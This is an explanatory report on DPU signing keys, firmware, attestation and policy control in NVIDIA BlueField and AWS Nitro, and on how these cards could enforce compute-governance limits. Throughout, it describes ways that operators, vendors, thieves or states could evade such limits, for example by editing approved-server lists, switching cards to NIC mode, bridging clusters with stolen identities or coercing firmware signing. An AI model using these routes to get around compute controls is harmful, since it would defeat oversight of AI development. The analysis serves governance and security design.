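# Who holds the signing keys and sets the policy for data processing units used in AI compute governance

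## What a DPU is and what its keys control

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a small computer on it. It sits between a server and the network and has its own processor, memory and firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), all separate from the server's main processor. Cloud companies buy DPUs mainly for speed and security, because the card takes over storage management, monitoring and network security, leaving the main processor free for other work. Intel calls its version an Infrastructure Processing Unit, which *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) counts as a DPU. "SmartNIC" is a looser term for a network card with a programmable processor.

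The cards also interest people who work on compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and data centres to verify or enforce rules on AI development. A card that handles a server's traffic can record or block that traffic, and software on the server cannot easily interfere. But what the card does depends on its firmware and settings, so a governance rule on a DPU can be no more trustworthy than the people who approve the firmware with a signing key and write the settings.

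### Where the card sits

An AI server usually has more than one kind of network card, and the DPU carries only part of the traffic. In the rack that NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* describes, 72 AI chips (GPUs) sit in 18 trays, each of which is a server. Every tray has four ConnectX-8 cards, with a combined 3,200 gigabits per second, for traffic between GPUs across the cluster (east-west traffic). The tray's single BlueField-3 DPU, at 800 gigabits per second, handles north-south traffic (storage, users' queries and data from outside services), as NVIDIA's *North–South Networks* explains. GPUs within the rack also connect directly to each other through NVLink, which doesn't use the network cards.

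A DPU in this position could log or stop a finished model leaving the building, but the data GPUs exchange during training wouldn't pass through it. A rule about that traffic has to run on the east-west cards. This looks feasible, since NVIDIA sells a version of BlueField-3, the SuperNIC, for traffic between GPU servers, and the design in NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* has BlueField-3 cards on both networks. NVLink traffic is harder to control, because a network card can cut one rack off from another but can't stop the 72 GPUs inside a rack from exchanging data.

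Inspectors would face much the same trade-off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) compares taps on the links between chips with taps further out, on devices such as network cards. Further out, data flow at around 100 gigabytes per second instead of terabytes per second, and the parts are more modular and easier to replace, but inspectors learn less about what the chips are doing.

### A rule for the card: the approved list

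Suppose a government allows a company a training cluster of at most 500 servers. Each server's card holds a list of the 500 approved servers and drops any data sent to or from a machine not on the list. A 501st server could be powered and cabled in the next rack and still be unable to join the training run.

Such a rule limits the size of a training run by limiting which chips may exchange data, since training the largest models takes a great many chips exchanging data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In a "fixed set", the chips in a pod can connect at high speed only to one another. With an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's cryptographic identities before they exchange data, and only a trusted entity such as a regulator can change how many partners a chip may have. The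 paper mentions network cards among the hardware that could carry such mechanisms. It leaves open whether anyone can build a flexible list that a moderately resourced attacker could not easily bypass.

A list of network addresses would be weak, because whoever runs the network can give server 501 the address of server 12. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, tie the list to cryptographic keys instead. Their design has a dedicated rule-checking processor at each node, which could sit in the network card, and it works roughly like this:

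1. The operator declares which nodes will communicate, with a unique ID for each.
2. The processor at each node looks up the public keys of its intended partners. It can use a table on the device, or it can ask an outside governance system, which may refuse or attach limits on bandwidth and time.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts its outgoing data with that key, and sends the key to the approved partners in a form that only they can decrypt.

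Server 501 could then receive every packet and read none of them.

### How a card checks code and reports what it is running

A signing key is a secret number used to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signing key's holder made the signature and that the file has not changed since. The public key cannot be used to make signatures, so a vendor can safely put it in every card it sells.

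The checking has to start from something nobody can rewrite, called the root of trust. It consists of a little code in permanent memory and the fingerprint of a public key, both of which the maker fixes in the chip at the factory. In secure boot, this code checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the card powers up, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has keys fused in at manufacture and uses secure boot, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

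A valid signature shows who approved the code, but the code may still be malicious or faulty. Attackers with physical access can also defeat the signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb a chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check so that the chip accepts unsigned firmware.

An old firmware release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone won't block it. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter in secure memory that never goes down. The card rejects any release with a version number below the counter.

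Attestation lets a remote party check what a card is running. The card computes a fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with its own private key, which ideally never leaves the card's security module. A verifier who already has the card's public key can confirm that the fingerprint came from that card and compare it with the approved firmware's fingerprint.

These changes don't have to depend on a single signature. Under k-of-n approval, a change takes effect only if at least k of n named parties have signed it, say three out of five. Petrie and Aarne want their devices to accept an update only if enough of the stakeholders the designers specified in advance have approved it. They add that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, so whoever controls one round of approvals may control all the rounds after it.

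### Five powers over one rule

The "keys" to a DPU give their holders at least five separate powers, which different parties can hold. Any one of these powers is enough to defeat the approved list or to use it against the people it covers.

The party that generates or certifies the key pair identifying a card as server 12's can let an ordinary computer pose as server 12 by keeping a copy of the private key or certifying a second key pair. Training data can then flow to a machine with no rule on it, even though the list is unchanged and every genuine card works as designed. A false entry in the table that matches IDs to public keys has the same effect. Petrie and Aarne expect the chip manufacturer to supply this table normally. For agreements between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table so that outsiders can look for discrepancies.

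The code that reads the regulator's list is firmware, so the firmware signer has the cruder option of approving a release that skips the check for server 501 without changing the list. Secure boot will accept this release because its signature is valid. The signer could also approve code that copies the company's traffic to an intelligence agency. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware that gives governments a view of the largest AI projects could also be used to surveil legitimate users.

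Policy authority is the power to set or change the rules, and using it requires no tampering with code. Its holder can add five thousand servers to the approved list or remove a competitor's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

An attestation report contains a signed fingerprint of the card's firmware, and a verifier decides whether that fingerprint is the right one. A dishonest or frightened verifier can vouch for a card whose firmware ignores the list. It can also reject good reports, which makes an honest company appear to be in breach, and the company may have trouble proving otherwise. A verifier who is independent of the firmware signer has a fair chance of catching a signer who secretly alters a release, because the altered release produces an unfamiliar fingerprint.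 This check is lost if the same party signs the firmware and verifies the reports.

If a thief steals the private key of server 12, the thief remains an approved partner until somebody revokes that server's identity. A revoker who is slow or under pressure can let this go on indefinitely. A revoker acting in bad faith can stop the cluster by revoking the identities of all 500 servers, even with no say over policy. Raising the rollback counter is also a form of revocation. If someone raises it past the newest release the owner can get, the card will not start.

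An attacker also doesn't need to corrupt many cards. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could split one training run between two supposedly separate clusters and use a few compromised devices as a bridge. The bridge would carry only the averaged gradients, the numerical updates that keep the two halves of the model synchronized, so two or three stolen identities might be enough instead of hundreds.

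### The parties, and two kinds of attacker

Five kinds of party could hold these powers. The vendor designs and sells the card. The owner possesses and runs the servers, and in a cloud is usually the cloud operator. A tenant is a customer who rents computing on those servers. A regulator acts for a government. A neutral body would be an organisation with no stake in the outcome, perhaps one that several governments set up together. Existing products divide the powers differently. On BlueField, the vendor signs the firmware and the operator sets policy, while Amazon holds all the keys to Nitro, the system of cards in its own cloud. Petrie and Aarne think a cloud provider could serve as a trusted intermediary for domestic rules. Rival states may not find anyone they would all trust in that role.

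Whether an arrangement is safe depends on who is attacking it. A hostile tenant may control all the software on the server, including the operating system, but cannot touch the card or the cables. DPU makers design for this attacker. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), a set-up guide for BlueField-3, treats the server as untrusted and uses the DPU as a barrier between it and the network. The card appears to the server as an ordinary network adapter, and administrators manage it over a separate network that the tenant cannot reach. *SADRA* (2026), a design for access control in data centres that pool their hardware, relies on the same separation. Software on the server can send requests to the card but cannot change its security settings or bypass its checks. With today's hardware, an approved list on a DPU would probably hold up fairly well against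 a tenant, as long as the owner wants it to.

A hostile owner controls the building, the network and the management system. In NVIDIA's guide, the administrator sets one root password for the management controllers of all the DPUs in the system, and the management software uses it to install and configure them. An owner with that password is the DPUs' legitimate administrator and doesn't need to hack them. The owner can also bypass the cryptography by running a second cable to server 501 or replacing the DPU with a plain network card. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that commercial hardware mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

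This matters because the owner is very often the party that a governance rule is supposed to bind. If a regulator trusts a cloud operator and wants help policing its customers, protection against tenants may be enough. If the rule binds the operator itself, or the government behind it, the design has to withstand a hostile owner, which requires monitoring the cables and cards as well as controlling the keys. Petrie and Aarne argue that for checking past behaviour, tampering only needs to leave visible traces, provided that inspectors can look for them. A rule that must hold in the future, whatever the owner does, needs an enclosure that disables the AI chip when somebody breaks in.

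### What exists so far

The governance uses of DPUs are still proposals, and as of late 2026 no publicly known AI cluster has a DPU that enforces a compute-governance rule. The cards are already widely used for other purposes. *SADRA* cites AWS Nitro and NVIDIA BlueField as deployed examples of network cards that keep security functions out of the server's reach. These systems protect cloud operators and their customers.

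*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four include verification devices outside the chip. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility, calling restrictions on networking between chips "speculative" when the chip itself enforces them and "near-term" when external infrastructure limits cluster size. An approved list on a network card falls somewhere between the two. Ansari also found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to sign before a large training run can start.

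The most detailed recent design avoids the question of shared keys as far as possible. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that computes fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an inspector can later demand the originals of any sample. Passive optical splitters let the data centre's operator see every bit that goes to the inspector, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. They have not built the device, though they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They chose this approach because a survey of chip verification methods found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might hide a flaw in the circuit design or substitute different silicon in the package. This matters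 for every arrangement of DPU keys, because a firmware update cannot repair such a flaw, no matter who signs it.

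## NVIDIA BlueField: the vendor signs firmware and the operator sets policy

Many AI clusters already include BlueField cards, so the cards are an obvious place to try a governance rule. ServeTheHome, a technology site, reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that every system in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation of AI servers includes one. Each card runs several layers of software. NVIDIA signs the firmware at the bottom, and the data centre operator can choose the operating system above it and set the rules for traffic.

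### The fingerprint in the fuses

On a BlueField card, secure boot starts from the fingerprint of a public key, which is held in the chip's fuses. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide, the key is stored outside the main chip, and the card compares it with the fingerprint before using it to check any firmware. If a check fails at any stage, the card halts or enters a special state.

Blown fuses are permanent, so the key fingerprint they store should last as long as the chip. An operator could overwrite the public key in external storage, but the new key wouldn't match the fingerprint and the card wouldn't start normally. The card therefore accepts only firmware signed with the matching private key, which NVIDIA holds. At this level, the operator chooses only which NVIDIA releases to install and when.

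### The card's operating system

Above the firmware, the card's processor runs a full operating system, by default a version of Ubuntu Linux. The operator's software for routing, security and monitoring runs on it, and it would be the easiest place to put an approved list.

A separate signature check protects this layer. It follows UEFI, the standard that most servers and PCs use to get from firmware to an operating system, and it relies on four lists:

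- The platform key (PK) identifies the party in charge of the machine, who can change the KEK.
- The key exchange keys (KEK) identify the parties who may update db and dbx.
- The signature database (db) names the signers whose code may run.
- The forbidden list (dbx) names signers and individual files that the card must refuse, even if db would allow them.

According to NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)*, a new BlueField card has an NVIDIA certificate as its PK, another as its KEK, and a third in db next to one from Microsoft. The Microsoft certificate is there because Microsoft signs the small program that starts Ubuntu. The operating system won't start if that certificate is missing, and NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* tells operators to prepare a recovery image in advance. The typical card in that guide also trusts Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and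 VMware, which makes server software. With these settings, any of the four companies could sign a start-up program that the card would accept.

The owner can replace every certificate, including the platform key, by following the instructions in NVIDIA's *UEFI Secure Boot*. The owner turns Secure Boot off, loads a file of new certificates and restarts the card, and the new platform key turns Secure Boot back on. Later changes to the certificate lists need a signature from the owner's key. NVIDIA gives "autonomy" as the advantage of this route, but the owner has to prepare the certificates and sign its own software.

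The owner can also keep the check off indefinitely without NVIDIA's permission, either in the card's start-up menu or remotely through its management controller. NVIDIA advises against this on production systems.

Some commercial products already divide signing between NVIDIA and the operator's platform. Armada, an infrastructure company, sells Bridge, a platform that sets up and manages GPU servers. According to Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot*, NVIDIA signs the card's firmware and Bridge signs the card's operating system. Bridge also sets the firmware version that every card must have, updates cards that don't match, and blocks downgrades. During Bridge's first-boot sequence, the card receives a machine identity certificate in addition to its factory identity. An operator with such a platform controls almost everything about the card except the firmware's content.

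### Programs for the accelerator

BlueField-3 also has a data-path accelerator, a group of small processors that can handle packets at high speed. A program on it could inspect, change or redirect traffic, so it's another possible home for a governance rule. NVIDIA offers customers a way to restrict which programs run there, which NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* still describes as a beta feature. It works as follows:

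1. The customer generates a key pair and sends the public key to NVIDIA's support team.
2. NVIDIA puts this "ownership key" in a configuration file, signs the file and sends it back.
3. The customer installs the file on its cards.
4. With the matching private key, the customer loads one or more root certificates and switches on authentication.
5. The card's firmware now runs an accelerator program only if the program's signature leads back to one of those root certificates.

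So NVIDIA has to countersign the first key. The documentation contradicts itself on whether NVIDIA also has to sign the certificates that follow. In one passage, NVIDIA's private key is used to sign the container that carries a certificate to the card, but in the step-by-step instructions, the customer signs it with the ownership key. The instructions are probably right, because they fit NVIDIA's *mlxdpa*, the manual for the signing tool, in which users supply their own private key and choose among three priority levels (NVIDIA, equipment maker and user).

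After the first signature, the holder of the ownership key has considerable independence from NVIDIA. The holder can transfer the card to a new owner by installing the new owner's key, without asking NVIDIA. The file that NVIDIA signs works only on cards with no ownership key, so NVIDIA can't use it to remove an existing holder. The holder can also block NVIDIA's own accelerator programs, because when authentication is on, they run only if the holder has loaded NVIDIA's root certificate.

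However, authentication is off by default, so any program can run. And because NVIDIA's firmware does all the checking, a new firmware release could remove the checks or accept another key.

### Who identifies the card and vouches for its code

NVIDIA also creates the identity that a BlueField-3 card uses for attestation, a chain of certificates that connects the card's reports to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes six levels. The firmware image contains the first three certificates, and the factory puts the fourth in write-protected memory. The card generates the last two every time it starts. One contains a fingerprint of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and the other contains a fingerprint of the running firmware. The private key for the sixth certificate signs the reports sent to a verifier.

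NVIDIA's certificate chain occupies the first of several slots on the card. Customers can load their own chains into the others, and presumably a regulator could too, with an operator's help. The regulator might, for example, certify the cards in a licensed cluster of 500 servers, and a verifier could then recognise those cards without relying on NVIDIA's list of the cards it has sold.

NVIDIA also publishes the reference values for the firmware fingerprints, through its online service. A regulator with its own certificates would still compare the reports with NVIDIA's values. It could instead measure a card it had set up itself, but a match would only show that other cards run the same release. To know what the release does, the regulator would have to inspect the code.

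Neither fingerprint covers a list that the operator keeps in the card's operating system. If the operator added servers to that list, the card would still produce valid firmware reports.

### Zero-trust mode

On BlueField, "zero trust" means that the card treats the server it is plugged into as untrusted. It doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

BlueField DPUs start out in DPU mode, in which the card's own processor controls the network connection and no traffic reaches the server until the card's virtual switch has loaded. But an administrator working on the server can still update the card's firmware or change its mode. This is a problem in a bare-metal cloud, where a tenant rents a whole server and becomes its administrator.

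Zero-trust mode takes these powers away from the server's administrator. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* lists the restrictions, most of which an operator can apply individually. The server can no longer take ownership of the network port, read the hardware counters, use the tracing tool or reach the card's processor over the internal link, and the card restricts firmware writes from the server. The data centre's administrator instead manages the card through the card's own processor or management controller.

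The same administrator can remove all these restrictions. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that sets them, only the card's own processor can fully lift them. This prevents a tenant from doing so, but an operator already has administrator access to that processor. The procedure doesn't require a signature from NVIDIA or anyone else.

In a third mode, NIC mode, the card acts as a plain network adapter. A BlueField-3 card in this mode doesn't start its operating system, so any list stored there stops applying. An operator can switch from zero-trust mode to NIC mode by going back to DPU mode, changing a setting and restarting the server. All the signatures on the card remain valid because the operator hasn't altered any code.

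### Astra and the training network

BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced at CES in January 2026, extends the DPU's control beyond north-south traffic to east-west traffic, the data that GPUs exchange during training. It runs on Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, where each server (a "compute tray") has a BlueField-4 DPU connected directly to the tray's ConnectX-9 SuperNICs, the network cards for east-west traffic. NVIDIA says this is the first time the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the server.

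Not all traffic flows through the DPU. NVIDIA explained in a later post that BlueField-4 installs and updates the rules and monitors what happens, while the SuperNICs apply the rules to the packets. Each tray has 7.2 terabits per second of network capacity. BlueField's own link provides 0.8 terabits per second, and four east-west paths provide 1.6 each. A rule that covered only the DPU's own link would miss eight ninths of the capacity, including all the capacity for training traffic between racks.

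The cloud provider sets the rules. It runs its control software on BlueField-4 and sends its policies through a separate management port. Tenants use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot access the management functions, even if they rent the whole server.

This improves the approved list if the aim is to control tenants. A cloud provider could allow a customer's 500 trays to exchange training data only with one another, and the customer would be unable to connect a 501st even if it controlled the operating system on every tray. The provider could also log rule changes for a regulator, and NVIDIA mentions clearer audit trails among Astra's benefits.

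Astra doesn't help the regulator control the provider, since the provider can admit tray 501 with an ordinary settings change. It may make things somewhat worse, because a thief or a government that takes over the provider's management system gets both networks at once. Its coverage is also incomplete, since NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for BlueField-4 limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms, and the NVLink connections inside a rack don't pass through the SuperNICs.

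### Where to put the approved list

A regulator that wanted BlueField cards to enforce a limit of 500 servers would have several places to put the rule.

| Place of the rule | Who can change it | How the operator could still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The card's operating system | The operator | Edit the list, install another operating system or use NIC mode |
| An accelerator program | The holder of the ownership key | Not load the program |
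| NVIDIA's firmware, with the list written into the code | NVIDIA | Keep older firmware, replace the card or run a cable around it |
| NVIDIA's firmware, with a separate list signed by the regulator | The regulator for the list, NVIDIA for the code | Keep older firmware, replace the card or run a cable around it |

A list in the card's operating system could be enough for a cloud provider that polices its customers under a licence and would lose the licence if inspectors caught it cheating.

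A regulator could perhaps hold the accelerator's ownership key, since NVIDIA says that the customer who signs the programs can be any party that writes code for the accelerator. But the regulator couldn't use the key to make the operator run its program, because authentication only decides which programs may run, and the operator's own software has to load them. The key may be more useful for controlling settings. Its holder can change a card's default configuration and stop users from changing it back, and might be able to block NIC mode this way. That would remove one of the operator's easiest ways to avoid the controls, though the operator would still control the operating system.

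Writing the list into NVIDIA's firmware prevents the operator from changing it but makes it hard to maintain. Whenever a broken server was replaced, NVIDIA would have to release new firmware for that one customer's cluster. NVIDIA would also be setting policy, which it may not want to do.

It would be more practical for the firmware to contain the regulator's public key and accept any list of servers signed by the regulator. The regulator could then replace a server on the list in an afternoon without telling NVIDIA. NVIDIA could still sign a firmware release that ignores the list, and the regulator would have to detect the change itself. No BlueField firmware is known to work this way today.

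### Adding a key holder to cards already in use

A regulator can't put its own key fingerprint in the fuses of BlueField-3 cards in a cluster that a company built in 2024, so any authority it has over their firmware must come from NVIDIA. The same is true of a neutral body or a group of governments. Any of them could ask for an ownership key or for new firmware that recognises their signatures, but NVIDIA must sign either one.

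NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* shows that customer-signed accelerator programs arrived in a firmware release, so a BlueField-3 card with older firmware could gain a new kind of key holder without a hardware change. NVIDIA could probably add a regulator's key in much the same way if it wanted to, or if a law required it.

NVIDIA can't give up its power to approve firmware alone on an existing card. It could release a version 10 that installs later updates only if the regulator has signed them too. If NVIDIA then signed version 11 without the regulator's approval, version 10 would not install it. But the firmware is in storage outside the main chip, and an operator with the right equipment could write version 11 there directly. When the card restarted, the code in permanent memory would run version 11 because it has a valid NVIDIA signature and a higher version number. BlueField-4 encrypts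 its flash storage, which might make this harder. Some newer chip designs, Caliptra and OpenTitan, provide for two signatures from the start.

The extra signature would therefore give some protection against NVIDIA acting without the operator. It would also restrain an operator acting without NVIDIA, provided NVIDIA had raised the rollback counter to prevent a return to version 9. It would not protect against the two working together, which they might well do if both were in the same country and its government told them to. A rival state would worry about this case most.

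Retrofits also pose a practical problem because BlueField SuperNICs come in NIC mode by default, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.9.4 (2024 LTS U4)*. A BlueField-3 SuperNIC in this mode has no running operating system to hold a rule. The operator would have to change the mode on every card and then maintain thousands of extra operating systems. It would also lose some of NIC mode's power savings and performance gains.

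### What NVIDIA could do, and what a government could order

NVIDIA creates each BlueField card's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the values that verifiers check against. A company that buys NVIDIA's GPUs already depends on NVIDIA for GPU firmware, so a rule on BlueField wouldn't force the company to trust anyone new. The change would be larger for a cluster with another maker's AI chips and NVIDIA's network cards, because NVIDIA would have power over a competitor's customers.

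The main limit on this power is that NVIDIA signs firmware but usually doesn't install it. The operator does that, on a network NVIDIA may have no access to. If NVIDIA signed a release that exempted server 501 or copied traffic to an intelligence agency, somebody would still have to install it on the cards. But most operators install security updates routinely and might never discover the hidden code. Comparing files with another customer wouldn't reveal it if everyone received the same release and the code ran only on cards with certain serial numbers.

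NVIDIA is headquartered in California, so US courts and agencies have the most direct authority over it. It is unsettled whether they could force it to sign firmware. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers by providing special software, which the phone would accept only if Apple signed it. Apple fought the order, but the government dropped the case the next month after getting into the phone another way, and no appeals court ruled on the question. Meanwhile, a judge in New York had refused to make Apple help unlock a phone in a drug case. A secret order on national security grounds might have a different outcome, and Congress could settle the question by law.

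An order to sign altered firmware would do the most damage if it also required NVIDIA to publish a matching reference value, because the altered firmware would then pass attestation. To catch the change, a verifier would need to inspect the source code, build the firmware independently and check that the result matched NVIDIA's file. A governance scheme that relied on BlueField would need NVIDIA to agree in advance to allow these checks.

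A government could also forbid NVIDIA from supplying firmware to a particular country, since US export controls cover software as well as chips. Existing cards should keep working, because the signatures on their current firmware would still be valid. But they would become less safe over time, because only NVIDIA can sign fixes for flaws in its firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw that could let a local user run code on BlueField and ConnectX devices. An operator cut off from updates would have to leave such a flaw unpatched or replace the cards.

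A government agency could also exploit unclaimed ownership keys. NVIDIA could sign an ownership file for the agency, which could install it on cards in transit to a customer. The agency would then control some settings and which accelerator programs run. Operators can prevent this by checking new cards on arrival and installing their own ownership keys early, so the risk is less worrying than altered firmware.

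Governments other than the United States also have leverage. Much of NVIDIA's networking business is in Israel, because BlueField came from Mellanox, an Israeli company that NVIDIA bought in 2020. Israeli courts may therefore have jurisdiction over some of the people who write the firmware. Any government can also give orders to operators on its territory, who control the card's operating system and set its policy. If American firmware ran in a Chinese data centre, for example, Washington could pressure the firmware signer and Beijing could pressure the operator. Each government would then have good reason to doubt a report that the cluster was obeying the approved list.

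The theft of NVIDIA's firmware key would be harder to recover from than the theft of an operator's administrator password. Someone with the password can change the rules on all the operator's cards, but the operator can change the password and restore the settings. If thieves steal the firmware key, they can sign code for every card with the key's fingerprint in its fuses, and NVIDIA can't replace the fingerprint on cards it has already sold. The thieves would still need a way to install the code. Operators already have one, so an operator who wants to evade a rule would probably get more use out of a stolen key than anyone else.

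## AWS Nitro: the cloud operator holds all the keys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its own cards, called Nitro, signs their firmware, sets their rules and keeps nearly all of them in its own data centres. According to AWS, every type of server launched since the beginning of 2018 by EC2, its server rental service, is based on Nitro. NVIDIA sells its BlueField cards to other companies, so the firm that signs their firmware usually isn't the firm that runs the machines.

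AWS designed Nitro so that even its own staff cannot read customers' data. It did not design these protections to hold the company itself to a regulator's limit on the size of a training run.

### The cards, the controller and the hypervisor

A Nitro server has a main board, where the customer's software runs, and one or more Nitro cards, which are separate computers in the same case. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the cards run everything that connects the server to the outside world, including networking and storage. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the hardware, and other AWS teams write the firmware.

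On AWS, the network adapters that carry training data between AI servers are also Nitro cards, so Nitro covers more traffic than a BlueField-3 DPU, which normally handles only north-south traffic. Nitro cards could restrict the traffic between servers to an approved list of 500 servers, but they could not restrict NVLink connections inside a rack. Rama (2024) reported that AWS was working with NVIDIA to extend Nitro's encryption to Blackwell GPUs and would support the same encryption on Trainium2, AWS's own AI chip.

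One card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust for the whole server. The server starts like this:

1. The Controller runs code from its permanent memory, which checks the next piece of firmware.
2. A security module releases the keys to the remaining software only if the firmware is unchanged. If something has changed, AWS's systems take the server out of service.
3. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip on the main board keeps the main processors from starting. The Controller checks the main board's firmware and then tells the chip to let them start.
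4. If several customers will share the server, the Controller loads the Nitro Hypervisor, a small program that divides the server into virtual machines. A bare-metal customer gets the server without it.

The Security Chip also prevents software on the main processors from rewriting firmware later. Bare-metal customers control the main processors completely, so without the chip they could leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

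Commands travel in one direction. AWS's management systems (the control plane) send a command to the Controller, which checks that the sender has permission and then acts on it or passes an instruction to the hypervisor. Each level returns results but never initiates contact with the level above it, as AWS's *Passive communications design* describes. Logs stay on the card until the control plane collects them. If the hypervisor tried to contact the Controller, AWS would treat this as a sign of a fault or a break-in. The hypervisor also has no networking software, so a customer who broke out of a virtual machine would still have no direct route to AWS's network.

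This makes the system hard to attack from below, but it doesn't restrict authorised commands from above, and only AWS can authorise those commands.

### How new firmware reaches a card

A change to Nitro's code goes through several stages, which AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* sets out:

1. At least one other engineer or stakeholder reviews the change, and so does an experienced engineer from a special review programme. AWS's security team and EC2's engineers also review significant changes.
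2. Automated quality and security checks run, and nobody can bypass them.
3. An automated pipeline builds, tests and signs the software. The private signing key is accessible only through this pipeline, which logs every signature.
4. A dedicated deployment system installs the release in waves across AWS's data centres. If it detects unusual behaviour, it goes back to the previous version.

AWS can update the cards and the hypervisor while customers' programs are running, with almost no noticeable effect. This lets AWS apply security fixes without waiting until a customer is ready for a restart. It also means that a server could pass an inspection and be running different code the next day, with no interruption to reveal the change.

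A thief who copied the signing key would still have to get code onto the cards, which would be difficult from outside because the cards take software only from AWS's deployment service. AWS also possesses the cards and could replace them if it had to. An intruder who took over both the pipeline and the deployment system would be worse, because they could sign code and deliver it to a large part of AWS's cloud.

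### What "no operator access" means

AWS makes a specific claim about its own staff. In the wording of AWS, there is no mechanism for any system or person to do any of the following:

- log in to a Nitro server
- access the memory of a customer's virtual machine or bare-metal server
- access customer data on encrypted drives, whether they are in the server or elsewhere on the network

AWS staff maintaining a server can use only a limited set of administrative commands. Every command requires authorisation and is logged, and none gives access to customer data. These limits also prevent engineers from investigating a fault on a working server directly, so in rare cases they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate test hardware.

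The claim is about the confidentiality of customer data. It doesn't limit AWS's power to choose the firmware, decide which servers may exchange data, or cut off a customer, all of which AWS needs to run a cloud. Matt Wilson, an AWS vice president, doesn't present the design as a replacement for trust. His slides for *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) list as one theme that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

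### The NCC Group review

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its claims about Nitro. Liguori describes the review as part of an effort to give customers more transparency (*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*). NCC published the report on 3 May 2023 (Redford 2023, *Public Report*).

The review examined the design. In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German version of the report, Redford and Kuan (2023) explain that they interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal documents on an AWS system without taking copies. They did no practical tests and did not review in detail how AWS had built any component. The hypervisor, the cards, the cards' firmware and the physical security of the data centres were outside the scope.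 Redford and Kuan state that NCC cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told it, or for whether the real system matches the design.

NCC assessed seven claims and found that the design fully supported each of them:

1. AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server.
2. No administrative command can access customer content on that server.
3. Employees have no way to access customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network drives.
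4. Employees have no way to access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs the use of these commands.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code on them directly.

In the sentence Liguori quotes from the report, NCC writes that "As a matter of design" it "found no gaps" that would compromise the claims. The review is therefore decent evidence that AWS planned the system carefully, but hardly any evidence about the code on a particular card.

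Redford and Kuan also relied on the argument that AWS has an incentive to make the restrictions work, because its employees have no business reason to read customers' data and the company would suffer if they did. This argument is convincing for confidentiality but much weaker for a limit on computing, because AWS makes money by renting out more servers and Amazon trains its own AI models.

### The Isolation Engine and its proof

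AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about one part of the hypervisor, which NCC left out. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced in 2026 that this part, the Isolation Engine, was available on all servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The Engine controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to run them and what resources they get, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. But only the Engine can now carry out operations that touch a customer's virtual machine, and it checks each request from the rest of the hypervisor.

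AWS wrote a mathematical proof about the Engine and checked it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every logical step. The proof establishes four kinds of property:

- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Functional correctness: each verified operation does exactly what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never stops because of an internal error.
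- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use.

The definition of confidentiality compares two possible states of the server, s and t, that look the same to an observer (s ≈ t) but may differ in another customer's private data. The proof shows that if s ≈ t before an operation, then step(s) ≈ step(t) after it, where step(s) is the state the operation produces from s. The observer therefore learns nothing about the private data. An operation that copied a hidden 0 or 1 into a public location would fail this test, because the two states would look different afterwards. Mulligan (2025) notes in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the theorem makes an exception for information that a virtual machine is allowed to disclose.

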